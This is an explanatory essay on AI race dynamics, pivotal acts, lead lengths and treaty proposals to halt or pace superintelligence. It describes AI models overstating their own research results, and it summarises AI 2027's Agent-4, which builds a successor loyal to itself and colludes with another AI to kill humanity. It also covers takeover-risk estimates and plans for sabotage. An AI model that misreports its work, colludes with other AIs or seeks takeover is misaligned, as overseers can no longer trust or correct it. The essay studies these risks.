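When progress is faster, developers come up with more new ideas in a lead of a few months. If AI takes over AI research, a leader could therefore pull far ahead before its rival reached the same point. Wildeford and Delaney had pointed out that the United States and China were only months apart. Hendrycks and Khoja make this argument against them, quoting Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who wrote that AI systems could help build better ones and so turn a temporary lead into a durable advantage.

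#### A two-month lead in *AI 2027*

Kokotajlo and four co-writers published *AI 2027* in April 2025. On the Dwarkesh Podcast episode *2027 Intelligence Explosion*, he and Scott Alexander described it as an attempt to forecast the next few years of AI progress in a concrete scenario. In the scenario, an American company, OpenBrain, races a Chinese company, DeepCent. China steals one of OpenBrain's models in early 2027, and by autumn DeepCent is about two months behind. By then OpenBrain is using Agent-4, an AI that makes a year's worth of algorithmic progress every week.

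At that speed, a two-month lead equals roughly eight years of progress at the old pace. Then OpenBrain's safety staff find signs that Agent-4 is misaligned, and a committee of company leaders and government officials has to decide whether to keep using it. The story has a different ending for each decision.

In the "race" ending, the committee keeps Agent-4 running because it doesn't want to lose OpenBrain's two-month lead. Agent-4 designs a successor loyal to Agent-4 rather than to people. OpenBrain keeps its lead to the end, but the American and Chinese AIs later reach a settlement that serves their own goals, and they eventually kill humanity.

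In the "slowdown" ending, the committee restricts Agent-4 and spends the time on alignment. The American government makes up for the delay by giving OpenBrain the computing power of its domestic competitors. Outside researchers join the project, which goes back to a type of AI whose reasoning people can read. Within months, the project builds an aligned system from it. The United States remains ahead, but the danger from China ends through a negotiated settlement rather than an attack that disables every Chinese computer.

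So even in a scenario with extremely fast progress, a two-month lead is enough only because a government merges the leading projects and alignment takes months. In the inequality, the merger raises L and help from capable AI reduces A. The scenario illustrates how the plan could succeed with a short lead, but it assumes how difficult alignment would be, so it isn't evidence that alignment would be that easy.

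#### RAND on when a lead lasts

Sytsma (2026), in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a report for RAND, asks when an early lead in AGI keeps growing instead of fading. He models a leading and a following economy. Let x be the gap in the quality of their AI and z the gap in how widely they use it, both on a logarithmic scale where zero means equality. If there is enough hardware, the gaps change at these rates:

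dx/dt = φ + λ₁x + βz

dz/dt = ξ + ρx + λ₂z

The constants φ and ξ are advantages that do not depend on the size of the gaps. λ₁ is negative if followers catch up by copying, and positive if better AI speeds up its own improvement enough to outweigh the copying. λ₂ is the equivalent for the use of AI. β measures how much experience from wide use improves the AI, and ρ measures how much improvements in the AI widen its use.

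A positive λ₁ makes the lead grow on its own, which is the usual idea of an intelligence explosion. But a lead can grow even if both λ₁ and λ₂ are negative, as long as β × ρ is greater than λ₁ × λ₂. For example, if λ₁ is −0.2, λ₂ is −0.3, and β and ρ are both 0.3, then β × ρ is 0.09 and λ₁ × λ₂ is 0.06, so the gaps widen although each would shrink by itself. The full model also includes computing hardware. A leader that earns more from AI can buy more computers, which lets it use more AI and earn even more.

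Sytsma ran 4,000 combinations of assumptions and gave the results in an online summary, also titled *Decisive Economic Advantage*. Depending on how long the initial lead lasted and how quickly investment responded, 40 to 60 per cent of the runs reached a point where the leader's income was 100 times the follower's and the gap was still growing. Self-improving AI played a part in 96 per cent of these cases. In 82 runs, the leader reached that point without it, almost always through investment in hardware. These shares depend on the range of assumptions Sytsma tried, so they aren't real-world probabilities.

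The model supports the claim that a small lead can become permanent, but gives less support to the claim that a few months' lead is enough for a pivotal act. With self-improving AI, the hundredfold gap took a median of about ten years to appear, and three years in the fastest cases. A project might need far less wealth than that to stop its rivals, but income is also a poor measure of whether it could. The model has no armies, alliances or third parties. It also assumes that everyone's AGI is aligned and reliable, so it leaves out the alignment work that takes up most of the 15 months.

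One of its results even strengthens the case that rivals would strike early. Sytsma tested what happens if the follower tries to slow the leader's research and restrict its growth. When the leader's income was already five times the follower's, these measures still prevented the hundredfold gap in over 90 per cent of the cases driven by investment, but in only 12 per cent of those driven by an intelligence explosion. Weak measures taken early worked better than strong ones taken late, so a government that accepted these results would act before it had proof that a rival was pulling away.

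#### How much research AI could do in 2026

In an October 2026 test for *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Epoch AI asked models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had not seen the human method. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 per cent of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 per cent. Two newer models, which already knew of the method, did better but did not fully solve the task.

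Jaffe and Sherburn's *TasteVal* tested a narrower skill, choosing experiments and drawing conclusions from them, on eight open-ended AI research tasks. A fixed coding agent ran the experiments. Claude Opus 5.5 used computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as the best attempt on each task by 24 recruited experts. The models' efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025.

These results are compatible, because choosing the next experiment well is easier to measure, and perhaps easier to learn, than having a new idea. The trend in *TasteVal* matters most for the plan. Suppose, generously, that a 2.3-fold gain in efficiency sped up alignment work by the same factor. Twelve months of alignment work would then take 5.2 months, and with a three-month act the project would still miss a seven-month deadline by about five weeks. After one more doubling, alignment would take 2.6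 months and the project would finish six weeks early. With a three-month lead, it would fail in both cases.

Using computing power more efficiently doesn't save an equal amount of time, because people would still have to check the results. Epoch AI found that the models' reports on their own work overstated what they had achieved. Such exaggeration is more dangerous in alignment research, where it could lead a project to launch a misaligned AGI, than in work on training methods, where it wastes money. On this evidence, AI may speed up capabilities research sooner than alignment research, because developers can measure capabilities more easily.

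The leader's competitors also benefit from its progress. Opus 5.5 is a public model, so rivals can use it in their research unless Anthropic prevents them. A company could keep its best research AI to itself and gain an advantage that wouldn't show up in tests of public models. But if its closest rival does the same, as Anthropic and OpenAI both reportedly do, neither gets far ahead of the other.

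A few months could therefore be enough, but only if AI greatly speeds up both alignment work and the pivotal act, rivals don't speed up as much, and nobody interferes. The 2026 evidence makes the first condition more plausible than it was in 2017, but gives no particular reason to expect the other two.

### Which parts survive

The need for a plan has grown with the number of capable developers, because it is now more likely that one of them is careless. Somebody still has to stop that developer or take away its means of building AGI. A single project with a short lead is poorly placed to do so, but a group of projects or states might manage it.

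For a group, L is its lead over the first capable outsider. By Raschka's count, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google together would have been only about three months ahead of China's Kimi K3.1 Pro in December 2026. Joining forces would therefore have given the three companies no more time than one would have had alone. If the group included the Chinese developers, its lead would be much longer, but it could not recall models that people had already downloaded, and it would have to control the computers needed to train stronger ones. The United States and China together have most of the world's AI computing power, so an agreement between them could achieve much of that control.

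Whether they would agree depends partly on what kind of game they are playing. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does. Katzke and Futerman think that a race to superintelligence is a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers to hold back if it expects the other to do the same. They give mutual restraint a value of 10 to each side and mutual racing a value of 1. If only one side races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. Let p be the probability that the other side holds back. Holding back is then the better choice if

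10p > 2p + 1(1 − p)

which is true when p is greater than 1/9, or about 11 per cent. But this low threshold depends on the assumption that winning the race is worth little, because the winner risks war, loss of control and the end of its own democracy. If racing alone were worth 9, the threshold would rise to 50 per cent. Governments that expect to control superintelligence safely will put its value closer to 9 than to 2, and they will need much more evidence that the other side is holding back. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, also argue that self-interest could lead states to a moratorium on superintelligence.

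Katzke and Futerman are hopeful about checking compliance because they expect a superintelligence project to be easy to tell apart from civilian AI, as in past cases where inspections have worked. The AI of 2026 doesn't fit this description well, since the model that chose experiments so efficiently in *TasteVal* is also an ordinary commercial product. In *Refining MAIM*, MIRI suggests a way around this difficulty, which is to move the red line much earlier, to the manufacture of advanced chips or the concentration of computers in data centres. Inspectors can see those more easily than they can judge what a model can do. However, a strict limit would also delay useful AI.

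States could also make losing the race less frightening. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, proposes mutual restraint and resilience instead of threats of preventive war. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, propose making the American AI industry more resilient to reduce the country's need for an all-out race. Other work at RAND suggests that a country or company that loses the race to advanced AI could pull ahead later if it copes better with accidents and disruption. A state that expects to survive second place has less reason to attack the leader or to launch an unsafe AGI in a hurry.

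Resilience offers less protection against a developer that doesn't believe its AGI is dangerous, because that developer's carelessness doesn't come from fear of losing. A coalition would need inspections and some means of enforcement to stop it. If the coalition used force, it would face some of the same risks of retaliation as a single project, but its members would not have to overpower one another first.

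## 2023 to 2026: what proponents proposed instead

In 2023 MIRI stopped counting on an aligned AGI and began campaigning for governments to halt AGI development. Others still wanted one project to have a long lead, but expected a government to create that lead. By 2026 the heads of several leading companies were calling for a joint slowdown. Each of these proposals kept some of the 2017 plan's requirements and dropped the rest.

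| Response | What it drops | What it keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Halt by treaty | The leading project, its lead and the aligned AGI | Stopping every other project, and a stable period afterwards |
| State-backed lead | The small independent project | A long lead, few competitors and secrecy |
| Joint pacing by several developers | The single leader | Time to check an AI before going further |
| Emulated human researchers | Disabling competitors | An aligned AGI and a lead long enough to use it |

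Only some of the people who proposed these responses had endorsed a pivotal act. Yudkowsky and Soares had built MIRI's strategy around one, and Bensinger and Wentworth had defended the idea. Scott Alexander had defended it with reservations. Christiano and Critch had not accepted it, and by Critch's account neither had the leading developers.

### A halt by treaty

In December 2020 Soares wrote that the secret research programme MIRI had begun in 2017 had "largely failed", because neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main effort. According to *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*, by MIRI's new chief executive, Malo Bourgon (2024), MIRI had long considered a treaty so difficult that it put more hope in alignment, despite the lack of progress. By the end of 2023 it had become less hopeful that anyone would solve alignment in time, and more hopeful that governments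 would listen.

The second change came from that year's public debate. In a March 2023 TIME article, Yudkowsky called for an indefinite worldwide moratorium on large training runs. It was the magazine's most-visited page for a week. The heads of DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. At a US Senate forum that Bourgon attended, the majority leader opened by asking everyone for their probability of doomsday.

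MIRI's new aim was an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI until people understood it far better and could keep it away from reckless or malicious users. If governments weren't ready for that, MIRI wanted them to build an "off switch", the legal and technical ability to shut down a dangerous project or the whole field later. Bourgon thought these efforts were very unlikely to succeed, but every other plan MIRI knew of seemed even less likely to. MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) reports that public communication and policy change had become the organization's top priority.

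One MIRI staff member dissented in the update, arguing that MIRI was better at research than at campaigning and would achieve more by influencing scientific advisers and decision-makers inside AI companies. A reader predicted that MIRI would gain little political influence but would succeed in discouraging people from technical work.

A treaty still requires someone to stop the other projects. The 2017 plan relied on an aligned AGI to do this, whereas Yudkowsky's TIME article relied on governments with ordinary weapons, which he wanted to be willing to destroy a rogue data centre in an air strike. In their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Soares argued that superintelligence built with anything like current techniques would kill everyone, and suggested that nobody should own more than eight of the best 2024 GPUs without international monitoring.

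MIRI's governance team turned this into a draft treaty. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose a coalition led by the United States and China. It would measure a training run by the total number of arithmetic operations:

- Above 10²⁴ operations, the coalition would prohibit the run. DeepSeek's R1, at about 4 × 10²⁴, would have been over the limit.
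- Between 10²² and 10²⁴, developers would need approval and would have to accept monitoring.
- Below 10²², anyone could train a model freely.

Under the proposal, nobody would be allowed to keep more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or their equivalent, outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Intelligence agencies and police would search for existing chips using sales records, electricity consumption, inspections and whistle-blowers. Companies could keep selling access to existing models. The coalition would first respond to violators with diplomacy and sanctions, and members could then disrupt a project by other means.

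Scher and colleagues argue that a halt has to include both the United States and China, and eventually everyone else. If the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the two countries paused together without enforcing the halt elsewhere, the next developer would probably catch up within a couple of years. Each period is a lead of the kind that plans for a pivotal act relied on, and a halt limited to one or two countries would only use it up.

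The draft would have drawbacks even if it worked. The United States would give up its technological lead, inspectors might learn secrets, and governments could misuse their new powers to monitor researchers. Scher and colleagues answer that the present course is more dangerous for freedom, because an aligned superintelligence built by a company might leave one to ten people in control. Plans for a pivotal act also risked leaving control with a few people.

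Scher and colleagues want the halt to begin before AI can automate much of AI research. After that, limits on training would not be enough, and governments would also have to control how people use existing models. Anthropic and OpenAI reportedly held unreleased models a year later. If any of those models can do most AI research by itself, the draft's limits would already be inadequate.

### What the delay would be for

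In 2021 Yudkowsky had asked what a delay of three months or two years would achieve if everyone still died at the end. A treaty that lasts for decades only partly resolves this concern, because people might still fail to solve alignment in that time. Yudkowsky later proposed making people smarter. According to Bourgon, Yudkowsky and Soares both believe that humanity should not attempt alignment at its present level of intelligence. They would first enhance human minds, for instance by uploading them (copying them into computers), and leave alignment to the enhanced people.

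Soares also preferred enhancement because he thought regulators would struggle to tell when it was safe to resume work on AGI. They could more easily judge whether an enhancement had succeeded, and the risks would be far lower. Arbital had already counted strong enhancement as a pivotal act, so a halt followed by enhancement would reach the 2017 plan's goal without an AGI.

Readers of the update doubted there would be time for uploading. One thought it was many decades away and dangerous AI only a few years away. Another feared that even a kind person, made superintelligent and left running for millions of subjective years, might accidentally destroy everyone else. A third suggested uploading many people with different values and enhancing them slowly, so that none gained much power over the others.

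Kokotajlo was more sceptical about the benefits. In 2026 a reader asked why his team had left enhancement out of its scenario for an indefinite halt. He said it was only one of several ways the world could become better prepared, and that enhanced people might also race to build superintelligence and get there sooner because they were smarter. The reader replied that if everyone's intelligence were three standard deviations lower, people might never notice the danger, so a shift upwards should reveal options that nobody can see today. Kokotajlo considered such a shift for the whole population almost impossible within 30 years and very unlikely within 60, even under a ban on AI.

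Enhancing a small group would be quicker, but if it means selecting embryos, the treaty must hold until the children grow up and learn the field. Little money goes into such work. One discussion of the idea cited, as its example of current funding, a $20,000 grant from Scott Alexander for software that predicts intelligence from DNA. He expected the predictions to be only tenuously related to a person's actual IQ.

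### Whether a treaty can outlast cheaper training

Better algorithms reduce the number of operations needed to train a model of a given ability to about a third each year, by the estimate that Scher and colleagues use. After n years, a model that now takes 10²⁴ operations would take

10²⁴ / 3ⁿ

This drops below 10²² in a little over four years. A model that the treaty now prohibits would then need neither approval nor monitoring. The limit of 16 chips would weaken at the same rate. Sixteen H100s running at half their top speed for low-precision arithmetic need about two years to perform 10²⁴ operations, but only about a week to perform 10²².

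Governments could keep lowering the limits, but eventually they would have to monitor home computers, which Scher and colleagues consider wrong and perhaps impossible. Progress can also come suddenly. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the required operations by a factor of about seven, equivalent to nearly two years of ordinary progress. The draft treaty therefore prohibits research that leads towards superintelligence. Scher and colleagues think this can work because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. The 2017 plan also tried to stop ideas from spreading, but its purpose was to keep one project ahead, while the treaty is meant to prevent anyone from developing the ideas.

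The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario published in July 2026, takes nearly the opposite approach. Under Plan A, the course it recommends, the United States and China agree by 2029 to jointly control the supply of AI chips and move nearly all of them to data centres that both can inspect. Companies must publish their new algorithms, and the two governments decide which are too dangerous to use. AI continues to improve under a shared limit until the mid-2030s, when it reaches the level of the best human experts. The governments then hold it there and use it for alignment research, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. In an interview summarised by Rodriguez and Cox, Kokotajlo described the aim as about a decade of slower and more transparent development.

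Plan A has a time limit because its designers expect the deal to weaken. Alexander gives three main reasons in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). The first is that treaties break down. The last nuclear arms agreement between the United States and Russia expired in 2026, and the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran barely survived two years. The second is that inspectors would miss about 1.5 per cent of existing chips, and a government that hid that many might need somewhat more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage with them. The third is that neither side can check what the other is doing once a university's computers can train a dangerous AI.

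Openness also worried some readers. One predicted that researchers who could publish freely would probably find an algorithm efficient enough for superhuman AI on modest hardware, and wanted severe penalties for spreading such knowledge. Kokotajlo replied that restricting speech would make it harder for the public to judge the risks. Another participant pointed out that if only the American and Chinese governments had the algorithm, each could run it without the other's knowledge. Neither openness nor secrecy, therefore, makes the deal safe once such an algorithm exists. Slower research would help by delaying the discovery, which the first reader gave as the main purpose of the penalties.

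*Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, raises a different objection, which is that Plan A holds back software while computing power keeps growing. Total computing power would grow about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. On the AI Futures Project's estimate, each tenfold increase makes an intelligence explosion about five times as fast. An explosion that would have taken a year would take about two weeks if the deal failed in 2033, and less than a day if it failed in 2040. Leads would shrink by the same factor, so a two-year head start at the old pace would be worth about one month in 2033.

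Plan A tries to deter cheating by making each side's data centres easy for the other to destroy. American ones would be in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada, and the chips would stop working without regular permission from the other side. Forethought doubts that a government would carry out the threat. If the United States cheated, China would have to choose between joining the race and destroying the data centres on both sides, which might even reduce its chances of winning. Forethought would rather freeze the number of chips and let software improve slowly. A contributor to the scenario also favoured restricting the supply of chips, and thought this alone might gain 15 to 30 years. A freeze on chips would gain less time if the cost of training fell faster.

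A treaty also has to specify who decides what. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that Plan A describes chip monitoring in detail but has no decision procedures. There is also little sign yet that governments want such a deal. According to *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*, a 2026 essay by the head of a think tank, 40 members of the US Congress, about 7 per cent, had publicly discussed AGI or loss of control. Of 1,534 submissions to a UN consultation on AI, fewer than 1 per cent mentioned extinction or a comparable catastrophe.

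### A lead created on purpose

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wanted the United States to win the race by a comfortable margin. In *Situational Awareness* (2024), he argued that AGI was plausible by 2027 and that automated researchers might then compress a decade of progress into a year or less. He thought a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be as decisive militarily as the American-led coalition's advantage over Iraq in 1991. He expected the US government to take charge of AGI development, and he wanted AI companies to protect their algorithms and models from Chinese spies long before then.

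Aschenbrenner's proposal keeps most of the 2017 plan, including the long lead, the secrecy and the small number of competitors. He wanted the lead to be long enough that the leader could use part of it to work on safety. The United States and its allies could then use their position to stop the spread of superintelligence and offer other countries a share of the benefits. A state would do much of what MIRI had intended a project with an aligned AGI to do. But Yudkowsky had warned that a government project would lack the alignment mindset by default.

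*MIRI's June 2024 Newsletter* (Harlan, 2024) reported Bensinger's argument that the US government should lead an international alliance to halt progress towards superintelligence instead of racing to build it first. A government that announces such a race also invites sabotage and theft that would shorten its lead.

Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed a related idea in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). A coalition of democracies would secure a lead in powerful AI and limit its adversaries' access to chips. It would use both its military superiority and an offer to share the benefits to bring other countries in. Amodei wrote about leads again in 2026, with a different emphasis.

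In *Should there be just one Western AGI project?* (2024), Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson of Forethought leaned, on balance, against merging the Western efforts. A merger would end the race among Western companies, but they found its effect on the lead over China unclear. A single project could pool chips and researchers, but it would lose the stimulus of competition, and China might respond by investing more. The effect on security was also uncertain, because one project is easier to guard but a more tempting target. They were more confident that a merger would concentrate power, because no other developer could check the people in charge.

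Ryan Greenblatt, of Redwood Research, asked what safety work would be possible with different amounts of time. His *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (2025) matches each plan to the political will available:

| Plan | Who is willing to act | Time for safety work | Main use of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Most governments, under a strong agreement | About 10 years | Extensive safety and security work during a slowdown |
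| B | The US government, which makes a longer lead a national priority | 1 to 3 years | Security, and slower progress through the dangerous stages |
| C | The leading company | 2 to 9 months | Making AI trustworthy enough to take over safety work |
| D | A small group of safety staff in each company | Almost none | Cheap measures that the company will accept |

In the 2026 scenario, which Greenblatt helped to write, Plan B includes sabotaging China, according to Timewell's *AI 2040 forecast explained*. The scenario adds a Plan S, an indefinite halt.

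Greenblatt first estimated the risk of an AI takeover at about 45 per cent under Plan D and 7 per cent under Plan A. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* reports that he later raised the Plan A figure to about 19 per cent. The extra time under Plan A would therefore remove about 58 per cent of the risk instead of about 84 per cent. These are one researcher's judgements, but the revision suggests that even a decade might leave much of the problem unsolved.

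Plan C is closest to the position of the leading companies in 2026. *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap*, a summary of a plan by Greenblatt and a colleague, assumes that a responsible company leads by 1 to 12 months. The company keeps improving its AI until the AI could do both AI research and safety research if it were trustworthy. The company then pauses and uses most of its lead to make the AI trustworthy. Finally, it hands the management of AI development to the AI, including building safer successors, and must keep some of its lead to give the AI time for this.

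In 2017, Yudkowsky wanted developers to understand their system in detail before using it. The roadmap lowers that standard to fit the available lead, and Greenblatt and his colleague would proceed at substantial risk if waiting seemed worse. They say the most likely outcome of Plan C is arguably a takeover by misaligned AI.

The roadmap also ends with something like a pivotal act. After the handover, competitors may still build an unsafe superintelligence, so the leading AI has to stop or outrun them unless it finds an alignment method that requires so few extra resources that they adopt it. The roadmap lists regulation, an agreement and sabotage as ways to stop them, and mentions that the leading company could even take over the world. The company would need to trust its AI with this decision after only a few months of work to make it trustworthy.

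The roadmap also describes an option that requires no lead, which it calls "self immolation". The leader stops improving its AI, lets competitors pass, and puts all its resources into safety work that it can give to whoever finishes first. This resembles the OpenAI Charter's promise to help a rival that was close to AGI, except that the leader would not wait for a rival it approved of. According to the roadmap, this option is quite unlikely because chief executives will want to stay ahead, and a competitor might not use the methods it received.

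### Several leaders slow down together

If the nearest competitors pause at the same time, none of them has to use up its lead over the others. On 28 July 2026, in the open letter *Pacing the Frontier*, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for this, which would make it possible to "deliberately pace" automated AI development.

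Amodei called for a slowdown in September, and OpenAI's Sam Altman, Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk backed him. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei outlined a law for the leading developers. It would require risk assessments and outside testing, put independent evaluators inside the companies, and let the government block risky training. Companies would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He opposed a general pause.

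The wait is between a sixth and a quarter of the year Yudkowsky allowed in 2017 for aligning an AGI well enough to use it. His year was for making one dangerous system safe, whereas Amodei's wait would apply again to each much stronger model. Four waits of 90 days add up to about a year. But if the evaluators found a serious problem that took a year to fix, the government would have to use its power to block the next step once the 90 days ended.

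A joint wait also uses up the group's lead over everyone outside it. China's best open-weight model was about three months behind in December 2026. If Chinese developers carried on at full speed, one wait of 90 days would use nearly all of the Americans' lead, and a second would put the Americans behind. The real effect might be smaller, because the leaders have stronger internal models and followers learn partly from what the leaders release. Still, repeated waits can hardly work without China, so the international part of the employees' request is essential.

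Companies can't easily arrange a slowdown among themselves. On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, claiming that their leaders' public support for slowing down amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors. The Associated Press reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* that Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks. Altman had said safety work need not wait for one. A law binding each company separately would avoid much of the antitrust problem, since the companies would not have to agree on anything.

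Such a law might also protect the companies that asked for it. Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026) that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that the companies would shape the rules to their own advantage. The charge has some merit, because large companies can pay for assessments and evaluators more easily than new competitors, and a slowdown among fewer companies is easier to enforce. But rules can help established companies and still reduce the risk. How much they entrench those companies would depend on details such as whether the wait applies only to the most capable models.

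Joint pacing requires much less trust in any one developer than the 2017 plan did. No company would get the power to stop the others, and outside evaluators would see work that the 2017 plan would have kept secret. But joint pacing doesn't end the acute risk period. Each new model would require another decision about whether to continue, and the arrangement would have to hold every time.

### The act without an attack

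A few people still defended pivotal acts, though not always as something to attempt now. In an online discussion, one critic said that an AGI built to end the acute risk period would amount to a superintelligent weapon. A defender replied that the acts they usually had in mind did not involve physically interfering with anyone. The first project would use an aligned AGI to develop fast emulations of human minds. The emulated people would then build a more powerful AI that pursued what humanity would want if it knew more and thought better.

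The defender admitted that the plan might still require someone to stop another project from destroying the world. The plan could avoid this only if the developers had enough of a lead, worked quickly, and ended up with an AI that could persuade everyone else to stop without deceiving or coercing them. It therefore needs a lead at least as much as the version that disables competitors, because under this plan competitors keep working the whole time.

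*Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap* reports an estimate that emulating a human brain might take three to five years, given fairly powerful AI, huge amounts of AI labour and perhaps trillions of dollars. The source of the estimate had very low confidence in it, and called the project very hard under Plan B and "almost hopeless" under Plan C. If E in the inequality A + E < L is three years and A is one, the lead has to exceed four years, which is twice what Yudkowsky considered adequate in 2017.

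The defender no longer recommended the plan either. They thought alignment was too difficult for humanity to rely on an aligned AGI, and preferred to stop AI development and work on human enhancement. The critic would consider less consensual options only if this failed. The defender asked how anyone would know it had failed before it was too late to try something else.

### Wei Dai's case against the original race

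In 2025 Wei Dai returned to his old criticism of MIRI's plan to build a Friendly AI. He thought the plan had been a mistake even given what people knew around 2013. His main reason was that a small team might face safety problems it couldn't recognise, so it could do everything it knew to be necessary and still launch an AI that destroyed the world. He had instead favoured delaying AI and producing more people of exceptional ability, for example through embryo selection.

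Some participants disputed Wei Dai's description of the plan. One objected to the suggestion that MIRI had meant to "take over the world" and thought the idea had been that someone, possibly MIRI, should do something world-changing. Yudkowsky's 2011 video supports Wei Dai on the main point. By around 2016 MIRI had turned to a more limited AGI, and some participants had known only the later version of the plan.

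One of them, who now believed that nobody should build AGI, argued that if someone was going to build it anyway, it might be right to build it first, provided one really knew how to align it. Wei Dai would not endorse even this, because people tend to consider themselves careful and others reckless. Every project could therefore believe it met this condition and join the race.

The defender then compared alignment with cryptography, where many people wrongly trust codes they designed themselves, but experts can build systems that are probably secure. Wei Dai replied that cryptographers earn this confidence by letting outsiders attack their designs. For an AGI, he wanted thousands of first-rate researchers to examine the design over years or decades, as happens before governments adopt an encryption standard. He had once asked Yudkowsky how a team with only one philosopher would catch that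 philosopher's mistakes.

Wei Dai thought MIRI's plan could not include such a review because the project needed speed and secrecy. A ten-year review would add 120 months to A, far more than a lead of one or two years could absorb. The secrecy that protected the lead would also keep out most of the reviewers. Yudkowsky had called a project with ten extra years for alignment "unrealistic".

The two agreed that anyone building an AGI should have to meet an extremely high standard of safety, and that nobody knew how to meet it. But they disagreed about how overconfident Yudkowsky had been, and about how far a project could lower the standard if someone else was about to launch an unsafe AGI.
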